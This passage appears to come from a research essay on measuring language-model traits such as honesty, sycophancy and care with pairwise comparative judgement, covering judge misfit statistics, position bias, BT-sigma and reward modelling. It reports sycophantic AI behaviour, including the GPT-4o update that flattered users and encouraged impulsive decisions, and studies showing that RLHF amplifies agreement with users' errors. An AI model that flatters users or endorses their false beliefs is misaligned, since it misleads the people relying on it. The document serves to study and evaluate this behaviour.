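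National proportions have no useful equivalent for language models, because a rule that passes the best 20% of models would pass some even if all were dishonest. A panel would instead have to read replies from different points on the scale and decide where they become acceptable. Comparative judgement is supposed to avoid absolute judgements like this, but the panel makes it only once, for a few carefully chosen replies, and the comparisons then determine which other replies meet the same standard.

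No More Marking argues that keeping a standard constant matters more than how it is set. That is reasonable for tracking pupils' progress but less convincing for deciding whether to release a model, because a constant pass mark that is too low would allow unacceptable models to be released year after year.

The average can also be the wrong measure to compare with a pass mark. Chang and colleagues say that EigenBench measures average behaviour and isn't designed to find rare, severe failures. A model that gives excellent advice 95 times and tells five dangerous lies may have a higher average than one that is decent every time. A developer could set a minimum average and also limit the share of replies that fall below the pass mark. Estimating that share requires a value for each reply, which takes many more comparisons than ranking models.

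### Measuring the same replies by both methods

These studies don't show whether pairwise judgement measures character better than a rubric, because none of them scored the same replies both ways. No known study has done so for honesty, sycophancy or care.

The closest match is *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), which had language models assess political texts for qualities such as grandstanding, using both separate scores and pairwise choices. The researchers compared the results with a scale built from human comparisons, which might have been expected to favour the pairwise method. Separate scoring tended to work better and cost less when they only prompted the models, but pairwise comparison helped when they trained models for the task.

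The researchers scored each text separately, but on a finer scale than the usual whole numbers. A language model assigns a probability to every score it might give, and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities. If a model gives a 70% chance to a score of 4 and a 30% chance to a 5, the text gets 4.3. This average captures small differences that whole numbers hide, and detecting such differences is one of the main attractions of comparison.

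People recognise grandstanding, like sycophancy, more easily than they define it, so the result is a reason not to assume that comparison will work better than scoring replies separately. But a reader can often judge grandstanding from the text alone, whereas judging sycophancy means working out what an honest reply would have been. Researchers could test this with little extra work by adapting EigenBench, because its judges already comment on each reply separately before comparing them and could score each one at the same time.

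## Finding out why judges disagree

When seven people compared models' kindness for EigenBench, they differed more from one another than from the LLM judges. A researcher who finds this much disagreement needs to know its cause to decide whether to collect more comparisons or ask the judges a different question.

Suppose ten judges choose the more caring of the two café replies. Seven choose B, which questions the plan, and three choose A, which praises it. One of the three was tired and clicked on the wrong reply, which is carelessness. Another tends to pick whichever reply appears on the left, which is a bias. The third thinks caring means making people feel supported, which is a different reading of the trait. If the two replies had been almost equally caring, the judges might have split without anyone making a mistake.

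| Cause | When the same judge sees the pair again | Where unexpected choices occur | What else to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Often chooses differently | On any pair, even a clear one | Decision times |
| Bias | Usually repeats the choice, but position bias can reverse it if the replies swap places | On pairs that differ in something irrelevant, such as length | Whether editing that feature changes the choice |
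| Different reading | Usually repeats the choice | On pairs where two aspects of the trait conflict | The judge's reasons |
| Close pair | Often chooses differently | On pairs with similar scale values | Whether other judges split too |

No single statistic separates all four causes of disagreement. Bias and a different reading of the trait are especially hard to tell apart, because both produce consistent patterns of disagreement. If judges are comparing replies for care, for example, a preference for warm replies could be either, depending on what care means, so someone has to define care before calling the preference an error.

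### Asking the same judge twice

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes how consistently one LLM judge repeats its own verdict from how often different judges agree. Suppose two judges disagree on 40% of pairs. If each also reverses its own choice on 40% of repeated pairs, random variation is enough to explain the disagreement. If each reverses only 5% of its choices, the judges have stable preferences that differ, and more comparisons by the same two judges will not remove the disagreement.

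Some reversals are normal. If a judge chooses one item with probability p, two independent choices will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% for an evenly matched pair and 18% when the judge chooses one item 90% of the time. Reversals on clear pairs are therefore much better evidence of carelessness than reversals on close ones.

### Infit and outfit

Repeats show whether judges agree with themselves. Misfit statistics show whether their choices agree with the fitted scale. For each comparison, let p be the predicted chance that the first item wins, and let x be 1 if the judge chose it and 0 if not. The difference x − p is the residual. A judge's infit is:

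infit = sum of (x − p)² / sum of p(1 − p)

If the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average squared residual equals p(1 − p), so the expected infit is about 1. A higher infit means the judge's choices were more surprising. The table shows the calculation for three choices. In the first, the judge rejected a strong favourite.

| Predicted chance, p | Outcome, x | Squared residual | p(1 − p) | Ratio |
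|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 9.00 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 1.22 | 0.58 | 10.67 |

Infit is 1.22/0.58, or about 2.1. A related statistic, outfit, is the plain average of the ratios in the last column, 10.67/3, or about 3.6. The surprising choice raises outfit more than infit because infit gives less weight to lopsided pairs.

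Infit and outfit point to different causes. *Dichotomous Infit and Outfit Mean-Square Fit Statistics* (Linacre and Wright, 1994) calculates both for people taking a test of 16 questions, ordered from easy to hard. The Rasch model used for such tests has the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model. Someone who carelessly missed the easiest question had an outfit of 3.8 but a normal infit of 1.0. Someone with special knowledge, who failed a block of medium questions but answered harder ones correctly, had an outfit of 0.9 and an infit of 1.3.

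By analogy, a high outfit alone suggests that a judge made a careless mistake on a clear pair, and a high infit alone suggests an unusual reading of the trait. Linacre (2002), in *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?*, considers infit problems a greater threat to measurement than outfit problems, and harder to diagnose. In Linacre and Wright's example, miscoding every answer raised outfit to 12.6 and infit to 4.3. A judge who misreads the question and keeps choosing the less sycophantic reply would produce a similar pattern, but the mistake is easy to correct.

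### How high is too high?

With only three choices, one slip largely determines a judge's infit. If the same judge makes 17 more choices, each with a 70% favourite, and picks the favourite about as often as predicted, infit falls from 2.1 to about 1.15. No More Marking's *Judge Infit* therefore advises waiting for at least 20 judgements, and gives different warning levels based on the company's own data.

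| Type of judging | Judgements per judge | Average infit | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school: short texts, many judges | 0 to 20 | 1.08 | 2.18 |
| Primary school: short texts, many judges | 21 or more | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Secondary school: longer texts, fewer judges | 0 to 20 | 0.90 | 1.36 |
| Secondary school: longer texts, fewer judges | 21 or more | 0.91 | 1.29 |

An infit of 1.5 would be unremarkable for a primary school judge but suspicious for a secondary school one, so no cut-off from schools will automatically apply to chatbot replies. No More Marking's own documents differ on when to exclude judges from its national moderation. *Judge Infit* sets the limit at two standard deviations above the other judges, while another version of the same text gives a fixed limit of 1.3. Jones and Davies call the two-standard-deviation rule arbitrary.

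Infit also depends on how far apart the items are. An evenly matched pair pulls infit towards 1, because when p is 0.5, the squared residual is 0.25 whichever item the judge picks, and p(1 − p) is also 0.25. RM Compare's *Judge Misfit* warns that a run of very close pairs can inflate a judge's misfit, but that is wrong for infit as defined here.

Bad judging is hard to detect from infit when the paired items are close together. A judge who tosses a coin for every choice would have an infit of about 3.8 if the items in each pair were two logits apart, 1.5 if they were one logit apart, and only 1.13 if they were half a logit apart. If several models are almost equally honest, infit can barely distinguish a careful judge from a random one. Bramley (2007), in *Paired comparison methods*, makes a related point about whole data sets, citing Wood's finding that random data can fit the Rasch model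 quite well.

No More Marking adds that infit is unreliable when AI has done most of the judging, and recommends looking at the rate of agreement between AI and human judges instead. The likely reason is that the scale is then based mostly on the AI's choices, so the AI will fit it well and a person who disagrees with the AI will appear to be the one judging badly.

### Replies that divide judges

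Summing over the comparisons that involve one reply, instead of those made by one judge, gives that reply's misfit. No More Marking suggests looking at any script with an infit above 2.0.

Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss the café until the owner has spoken to an accountant. Half the judges consider this deeply caring and half consider it cold, so the reply ends up in the middle of the scale. If half its opponents are 1.5 logits above it and half are 1.5 logits below, an ordinary middling reply would win 18% of its comparisons with the stronger group and 82% with the weaker one. The divisive reply wins about half its comparisons with each group, which gives it an infit of 2.4. It has the same scale value as a reply everyone finds mediocre, so only the misfit distinguishes the two.

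RM Compare's *Item Misfit* lists several reasons why a piece of work might divide judges. The work may be unusually original, the task may be ambiguous, or the judges may weigh qualities such as creativity and technical accuracy differently. RM Compare recommends keeping such work in most assessments and using it to discuss what the judges are looking for. When the stakes are high, it suggests checking whether the main conclusions change without it. For a test of character, the divisive replies may be the most useful to read, because they show where the definition of the trait is unclear.

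Researchers can also group residuals to test for a particular bias. Bramley gives the example of examiners judging scripts from their own exam board. With LLM judges, a researcher could group the comparisons that include a reply from the judge's own developer's model, or those in which one reply is much longer. If the judge's unexpected choices consistently favour its developer's model or the longer reply, that is evidence of bias, provided the other judges don't show the same pattern.

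### What happens when dissenters are removed

Misfit measures distance from the group, so it depends on how many people hold each view. Suppose some judges think care means warmth and choose reply A 90% of the time, while the rest think it means concern for the user's future and choose B 90% of the time. If they judge only pairs that set these two qualities against each other, and the fitted scale matches the overall share of wins, their infit would be:

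| Judges favouring warmth | Judges favouring concern | Infit of the first group | Infit of the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.65 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.60 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All the judges are equally consistent, and every row contains the same two views of care. Yet infit looks very poor for a lone dissenter and perfect when the judges are evenly split. It is therefore good at finding an isolated judge but can miss a deep division between judges.

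If the researcher removes the two dissenters from the second row, reply A's share of wins rises from 74% to 90%, and its lead over B grows from 1.0 to 2.2 logits. The remaining judges all have an infit of 1, and the SSR will usually rise too because the items are further apart. These statistics all look better, but the scale no longer reflects the dissenters' view that care includes telling people what they need to hear. The same could happen with honesty if most judges count only false statements and a minority also object to misleading omissions.

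Jones and Davies have a more practical objection. In their experience, removing a misfitting judge and refitting the scale can produce new misfits, which leads to a cycle of removals. They rarely find the misfit statistic informative and advise against reporting it, though they acknowledge that other researchers have found it useful. RM Compare advises talking to judges before excluding anyone, because a judge with high misfit may have misunderstood the task or noticed something the others missed.

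Leaving out a misfitting judge sometimes has little effect on the outcome, as in a comparison of mathematics exams that Bramley describes. A researcher can check this by fitting the scale with and without the judge, and can then publish both results.

### Reversing the order

It is easy to test whether the order of the texts biases an LLM judge, because a researcher can show it every pair in both orders. Brocai and Becker (2026) did this with six LLM judges in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, using 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding and 200 pupils' essays that people had marked. They checked how often each judge kept its choice when the texts swapped places, and how well its ranking matched the human one. The table shows four of the judges on the school texts.

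| Judge | Same choice in both orders, closest quarter of pairs | Same choice in both orders, farthest quarter of pairs | Rank correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |

Gemma-3-4B nearly always picked the first text when the pair was close, but it still ranked the texts almost as well as GPT-5.4-nano. Showing each pair in both orders turned its reversals into ties, and its remaining choices on clear pairs were enough for a reasonable ranking. Across both sets of texts, a judge's consistency on the farthest pairs correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of its ranking, compared with only 0.25 for consistency on the closest pairs. These correlations are based on 12 data points, but they agree with the theory that reversing a verdict is strong evidence of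 error when the gap is large and much weaker evidence when the pair is so close that verdicts are near chance.

An overall reversal rate combines clear and close pairs, so it may lead a developer to reject a useful judge. For honesty or care, there is usually no known ranking to identify the clear pairs, so the developer would have to rely on other judges or on replies written to be clearly different. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more when the models being compared are nearly equal.

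Researchers have two common ways to correct for the order in which a judge sees two replies. Suppose a judge gives reply A an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. One method averages the two, which gives 60%. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (Fathullah and Gales, 2025) describes the other, which estimates a "home advantage", as sports statisticians do. In logits, A leads by 0.49 and coming first adds 0.90. A lead of 0.49 corresponds to 62%, so the two methods nearly agree here.

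The home-advantage model doesn't need every pair to be judged in both orders, but it assumes that the advantage is the same for every pair. The advantage differs between judges, and *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a separate position bias for each judge.

### Preferences that go in circles

A second check on LLM judges is the cycle rate, the share of all possible triples in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices give a rate of 25% because two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are cycles.

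If every pair has one winner, the number of cycles follows from the number of wins, w, of each of the n items:

cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of w(w − 1)/2

Suppose five replies have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins. The sum is 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7, so three of the ten triples are cycles, a rate of 30%. Five items can form at most five cycles. The coefficient of consistency, which Kendall and Smith introduced for human judges, compares the actual number of cycles with this maximum. Here it is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4.

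A judge can avoid cycles within one run and still rank the same items differently in the next. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) tested for both problems in *Can LLMs Rank?* by having three LLMs decide which homeless households or emergency patients should have priority. Llama produced the fewest cycles within a run, while Qwen's rankings were the most similar from one run to the next. Pokharel and colleagues recommend reporting both measures, and note that neither can detect a judge who is consistently biased.

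Cycles may also become a less useful warning as judges improve. When Brocai and Becker combined both orders and treated reversals as ties, full cycles practically disappeared for all six judges. Mostly a milder pattern remained, in which A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. This is reasonable for a judge that can't see small differences, because two differences that are each too small to notice may add up to one that is large enough.

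### BT-sigma

Some researchers use such inconsistencies to decide how much weight to give each judge. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents BT-sigma, a version of the Bradley-Terry model that estimates each judge's reliability while it fits the scale, without human labels.

The method uses the probability that each LLM assigns to its answer, averaged over both orders. Write p_kij for the probability that judge k gives to item i being better than item j, and F(z) for 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The likelihood is:

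L = product over all judges and pairs of F((s_i − s_j)/σ_k)^p_kij · [1 − F((s_i − s_j)/σ_k)]^(1 − p_kij)

All the judges share the scale values s, but each has its own σ_k. Suppose two items are one logit apart. A judge with σ = 0.5 should favour the better one 88% of the time, and a judge with σ = 2 should favour it 62% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scale values and σs that together maximise L.

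If every σ is 1, this is the same as averaging the judges' probabilities and fitting one ordinary scale. When σ varies, judges with a smaller σ get more weight. At the best-fitting values, the sum of (p_kij − F((s_i − s_j)/σ_k))/σ_k over all judges and opponents is zero for each item. A judge with σ = 0.5 therefore has four times as much influence on the scale as a judge with σ = 2 whose probabilities differ from the model's predictions by the same amount. A judge whose answers often form cycles can't match any scale closely, so it tends to get a large σ and little weight.

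Qian and colleagues tested the method with eight open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Their main data set, SummEval, contains 100 news articles, each with 16 machine-written summaries that people rated on four qualities. The table gives the rank correlation with the human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
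| Eight judges with equal weight | 53.9 | 47.9 | 42.7 | 53.1 | 49.4 |
| Eight judges with BT-sigma | 57.4 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 54.2 | 50.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B alone | 61.2 | 44.9 | 40.2 | 55.3 | 50.4 |

BT-sigma raised the overall correlation from 49.4 to 50.5, and most of that small gain came from coherence. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, did almost as well, but identifying it as the best required human ratings, which BT-sigma did not need. On Topical-Chat, a set of dialogue responses, BT-sigma raised the correlation from 58.5 to 59.9.

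A judge's estimated reliability, 1/σ, correlated at 0.90 with its freedom from cycles on SummEval, and at 0.72 with its agreement with people. Both figures are rough because there were only eight judges, but they suggest that BT-sigma measures consistency more directly than accuracy. That works well when the inconsistent judges are also inaccurate, as they tended to be here.

The cycle rates need some caution. Qian and colleagues report an average of 0.44 for judgements of how engaging the Topical-Chat responses were, but the highest possible rate is 0.40 if every pair has one winner. Each dialogue has six responses, which form 20 triples, and at most eight of these can be cycles. They probably counted cycles before averaging the two orders, so a judge could prefer each reply to the other depending on which came first. If so, the correlation of 0.90 partly reflects position bias.

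### Judges who are consistently wrong

BT-sigma can give a confident judge more influence than it deserves. Suppose two judges each give reply A an 80% chance of being more caring than B, and a third gives B a 99% chance. Averaging their answers gives A a 54% chance. But BT-sigma fits the three answers best by putting B ahead, giving the third judge a small σ and treating the other two as noise. This is desirable if the third judge has recognised flattery that the others missed, but if it is merely overconfident, BT-sigma has discounted two better judges.

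A bias shared by most of the judges is even harder to detect. If seven of eight LLMs consistently prefer warmth to frankness, they will have few cycles, stable repeats and normal infit. Qian and colleagues say that without a known truth, nobody can distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains why better statistics won't solve this. Suppose a reply measures 1.2 logits. That could be 1.2 logits of care, or 0.2 logits of care plus a bonus of 1.0 for its warm tone. Both explanations predict the same choices, so any correction requires an assumption about the size of the bonus. In tests of 15 LLM judges, cheap models strongly preferred longer answers but the most advanced ones showed no such preference, so applying one standard correction to all of them would have been a mistake. To measure the bonus for warmth, a researcher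 needs evidence from outside the original comparisons, such as pairs in which only the tone differs.

### Allowing for more than one scale

BT-sigma assumes that judges differ only in how sharply they see a common scale. The model in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) also treats reliability as separate from differences in preference. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, add the differences in preference. In the simplest version of their model, the log-odds that judge k prefers item i to item j are:

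γ_k(μ_i − μ_j) + u_k(v_i − v_j)

The first part contains the consensus scale μ and judge k's sensitivity to it, γ_k. The second part is another dimension on which items differ (v) and judges may have opposite preferences (u_k), similar to the lenses in EigenBench.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the need for an extra dimension with three answers to a coding question. Answer A is correct but terse, B is polished but contains a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. An expert has a 62% chance of preferring A to B, while two general judges each have only a 15% chance. Pooling the three judges gives A a 31% chance of beating B, so the faulty answer ranks higher, and more comparisons only make that result more certain. Adjusting for how sharply each judge distinguishes answers on a common scale can't fix this, because the expert's preference runs in the opposite direction. The extra dimension shows that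 the expert and the general judges are applying different standards.

In a simulation with six judges who knew mathematics and three who knew coding, this model recovered the correct ranking in 48 of 50 runs. A model that allowed only for differences in sensitivity recovered it in 35, and ordinary pooling never did. On real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, this model correctly predicted 65% of the choices left out of its fitting, compared with 58% for the simpler models. One LLM judge, GLM-4.5-Air, had unusually high sensitivity to the consensus but also unusually large disagreements with it. A method that measured only sensitivity could have wrongly ranked this judge as the best.

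The extra dimension doesn't show who is right, because the consensus is by definition the average of the panel's judges. In the coding example, the faulty answer still scores higher on the consensus. A large, coordinated bias can also distort the consensus. When Yu and colleagues added a biased source with about as many comparisons as all the genuine judges together, the new consensus correlated with the original at only 0.17 on Chatbot Arena and at −0.33 on another data set.

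### A practical sequence

A researcher who finds that judges disagree about a trait can investigate in this order, starting with the cheapest checks:

1. Repeat some pairs, both clear and close. With 100 repeats, a reversal rate of 20% has a standard error of four percentage points. People should see the repeats after a break, and LLM judges must produce new answers instead of stored ones.
2. Reverse the order. LLM judges can see every pair both ways. For people, it is enough to randomise the sides and look for anyone who chooses the left far more than half the time.
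3. Calculate infit and outfit for judges and replies, starting with outfit because its causes are easier to find, as *Misfit diagnosis*, a guide to Rasch software, recommends. Then group the residuals by suspected biases, such as length.
4. Read the pairs with the largest residuals and ask the judges for their reasons. If warmth or length seems to explain their choices, edit that feature alone and ask again.
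5. Fit a second dimension, and keep it only if it predicts new choices better than a single scale does.

If judges are careless or misunderstand the task, the researcher should retrain them, or rewrite the prompt if the judge is an LLM. Decision times can help identify careless people, but RM Compare found that faster judges were not automatically more likely to misfit. If judges disagree only because the pairs are close, the researcher can collect more comparisons or accept a tie instead. Fathullah and Gales choose the next pair by the probability that its current order is wrong, which roughly halved the comparisons they needed. This is adaptive pairing, so a researcher who uses it should not trust an uncorrected SSR.

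Reweighting judges is suitable when they agree on what the trait means but some are noisier than others. It is a poor response to a real difference of opinion, because it gives one opinion more influence without anyone having argued for it.

When the disputed pairs show that judges are mixing two qualities, the researcher can ask about each quality separately. For example, the researcher can ask every judge which reply makes the user feel more supported, and then which does more to protect the user's interests. Judges who disagreed about which reply was more caring may agree on both questions.

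Sometimes judges understand each other and still disagree about what care or honesty requires. The researcher can then report two scales for the same question, one for each group of judges, along with the size of each group. To avoid finding groups that exist only by chance, the researcher should identify them from one set of scenarios and check that they disagree in the same way on another. For example, a new model might be more caring than its predecessor according to judges who value reassurance, and less caring according to those who value frank advice, even if the average across all judges showed no change.

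## What comparative judgement shares with reward modelling

Developers use pairwise choices to train language models as well as to measure them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from annotators' choices to score replies, and its scores guide the training of a chatbot. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, so a developer training a chatbot and a researcher building a scale of honesty fit the same equation, though they ask their judges different questions.

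### The same likelihood

For each comparison, the developer wants the reward model to have a low value of this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here r(x, chosen) is the score for the reply the annotator chose in answer to prompt x, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives this loss from the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood. In comparative judgement, the researcher maximises the sum, over all comparisons, of:

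log P(winner beats loser) = log σ(s_winner − s_loser)

The two expressions are the same apart from the minus sign and the letters, so minimising one is the same as maximising the other. Suppose a reward model scores two replies to the café owner, giving A 0.9 and B 2.1. The gap of 1.2 means B should win 77% of the time. The loss is 0.26 if the annotator chose B and 1.46 if the annotator chose A. If a reward model could give any score to any reply, it would learn the Bradley-Terry values from a set of comparisons, up to an additive constant.

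Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. It also shows that adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. This means the zero of the Bradley-Terry scale is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. If a reply to a prompt about a café scores 3 and a reply to a prompt about a poem scores 2, the first reply isn't necessarily better.

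### Differences between measuring and training

| | Trait scale | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | Each item in the study | Any reply, including new ones |
| Comparisons per item | Often 20 or more | Often one |
| Question | Which reply shows more of a named trait? | Which reply is better? |
| Judges | A panel whose disagreements can be studied | Many annotators, pooled |
| Usual check | SSR or split-halves reliability | Accuracy on new comparisons |
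| Use of the scores | Describing models | Changing a model |

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, asked when the Bradley-Terry formula is justified with so few comparisons per reply. Chatbot Arena had collected 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model, which is plenty to estimate a value for each. In reward model training data, a reply typically appears in only one comparison, so fitting a separate value to each reply would make each winner's value infinite.

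A reward model calculates the score from features of the text, so it can score replies that nobody has compared. It also applies the annotators' habits to those replies. If annotators tend to choose replies that open with praise, the model may learn to give higher scores to praise everywhere. On a trait scale with a separate value for each reply, praise can only affect the scores of replies that judges compared.

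Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a smooth enough reward, a neural network's estimates approach the true reward up to a constant. They assume that every reply has a fixed true value, to which each annotator adds a personal bias. They also assume that, for any prompt, the difference between an annotator's biases towards two replies follows a logistic distribution centred on zero. Bias therefore averages out, so a liking for flattery that most annotators share can't count as bias. It becomes part of the "true" reward, which the reward model will learn under the proof's conditions.

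Sun and colleagues also see no theoretical reason to compare only replies to the same prompt. Replies to different prompts differ more in quality on average, so annotators should make fewer mistakes when comparing them. These comparisons would also give scores from different prompts a shared zero point. Comparing across prompts is riskier for traits, because a judge comparing praise for a café plan with praise for a poem has to work out how much praise the plan and the poem each deserved.

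The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons held out from training. Even the true scores can't predict every choice. If their variance is 1, they would predict about 73% of choices between random pairs, and if it is 0.25, about 63%. With enough comparisons, the SSR could approach 1 in both cases, so a reward model with 70% accuracy isn't necessarily less reliable than a trait scale with an SSR of 0.90.

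Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, ran into such a limit. In its HUMAINE project, people talk to two anonymous models and compare them. *The State of HUMAINE* reports that no method Prolific tried could predict much more than 66% of the choices from the conversations. Prolific hasn't yet asked people to repeat their judgements, so it can't tell how much of the rest is due to people judging inconsistently.

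### How general preference can reward sycophancy

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provided early evidence that annotators reward agreement. It analysed comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models, and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred.

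Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. In their idealised version of training, the new chance of a reply is proportional to

old chance × exp(β · reward)

where β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing replies get 0.5 more reward than corrections. That gap corresponds to annotators choosing the agreeing reply 62% of the time. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5β):

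| Strength of training, β | Chance that the model agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 8 | 93% |

The size of the reward gap matters in this formula. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank replies correctly, but that is enough only for methods that pick the highest-scoring reply.

Most annotators can prefer agreement without creating a gap in its favour, because the Bradley-Terry model averages log-odds. If an agreeing reply wins 60% of its comparisons with each of nine corrections but only 1% of those with a tenth, especially good correction, the average log-odds are about −0.09, slightly in favour of correcting the user.

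Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the one a reward model scored highest, sycophancy rose with the number of replies on these prompts and fell on the others.

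Agreement is sometimes right, so a human preference for agreeable replies is not necessarily a preference for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) judged whether the user's claims were valid before counting agreement as sycophancy in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. The gap was smaller in Chatbot Arena data and almost absent in Community Alignment, a study of diverse values in which annotators in five countries compared replies. Many of the gaps in favour of agreement occurred where agreement was appropriate.

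The data sets differed most where agreement would do harm. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preferred reply in Chatbot Arena was the more agreeable one 23.4 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, it was the more agreeable one 2.3 points less often. The result seems to depend on who judges and what the researchers ask them to do. Chatbot Arena's voters usually judge answers to their own questions, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes sycophancy worse, because someone who holds a misconception may prefer the reply that repeats it.

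Pooling comparisons of many models can also exaggerate how much voters reward sycophancy. In 49,383 HUMAINE votes, a reply that an LLM rated one standard deviation more sycophantic than its rival had 33% higher odds of winning. The increase was only 12% after Prolific controlled for each model's overall strength. This difference would make more sense if stronger models flattered more. Prolific instead attributes it to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but that seems backwards, since such models would lose often and make flattery look less successful.

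The remaining 12% is modest, since a similar lead in how well the reply achieved the user's goal raised the odds by 28%. But training can amplify a small, steady advantage like this.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause.

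The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

The checks before release also relied on general approval. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI had no release check specifically for sycophancy, and has since said it would add one.

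A thumbs-up rates a single reply, so the rollback is not evidence against pairwise comparison itself. Both the added reward and the user trials measured whether people liked the model. A sycophancy scale, built from either comparisons or rubric scores, would have measured something the trials did not.

### Which traits do preferences encourage?

A developer can look for such problems in the preference data before training. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, points out that leaderboards based on people's votes don't show why one model does better than another. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, offer a tool that estimates which traits voters favour.

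The tool takes pairs of replies for which people have already chosen a favourite. For each pair, an LLM judge decides which reply shows more of a trait, such as confidence, or that the trait doesn't distinguish them. These are rubric-free comparative judgements of a named trait. The tool then compares them with people's choices:

strength = kappa × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the replies, and kappa is calculated on only those pairs. Suppose one reply is more confident in 400 of 1,000 pairs, and people prefer the more confident reply in 260 of those 400. Relevance is 0.40, agreement is 65%, and kappa is (0.65 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.30. The strength is relevance times kappa, or 0.12.

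In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from 2024, the most strongly encouraged traits were structured formatting (strength 0.17), verbosity (0.16) and factual correctness (0.11). Admitting limits or uncertainty was discouraged (−0.05). When two replies differed on this trait, the one that admitted more won only about 41% of the time. This preference is a bad sign for honesty and resembles the examiners' dislike of blank answers.

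Agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong had a strength close to zero in all three data sets that Findeis and colleagues studied. But this is mainly because few pairs differed in this way. Converting kappa back into win rates gives a different picture:

| Data set | Pairs that differ in this trait | Wins for the reply that agrees with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, open voting by users | 5% | about 65% |
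| PRISM, conversations about values | 5% | about 46% |
| MultiPref, expert and non-expert annotators | 2% | about 32% |

These results, like Bhattacharjee's, suggest that Chatbot Arena voters reward sycophancy more than other annotators do. A developer should look at kappa and relevance separately, because a reward model can learn a strong preference from a small share of the data.

To check the tool's LLM judge, one of the researchers labelled 100 pairs for ten traits. Where both considered a trait relevant, the LLM chose the same reply as the researcher 86% of the time on average. Their choices matched only 61% of the time for factual correctness, and the ten traits didn't include agreeing with the user or agreeing with errors. Findeis and colleagues also caution that a correlation doesn't prove that people chose a reply because of the trait.

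### Does naming the trait solve the problem?

An annotator who enjoys praise may pick the flattering reply when asked which of two replies is better. If asked which is more sycophantic, the same annotator may still recognise the flattery, which then counts against the reply. Naming the trait therefore removes the most direct way for flattery to be rewarded.

In comparative judgement, people's general liking for a reply can still influence their answers. HUMAINE asks participants to compare models on task performance, communication style, ease of interaction and trust, as well as overall. A single factor explained 65% of the variance in these five answers. Prolific interprets this as a halo effect, in which people mostly record one overall impression. People who like a reply for its flattery may therefore also judge it more honest and caring, and may underrate its sycophancy.

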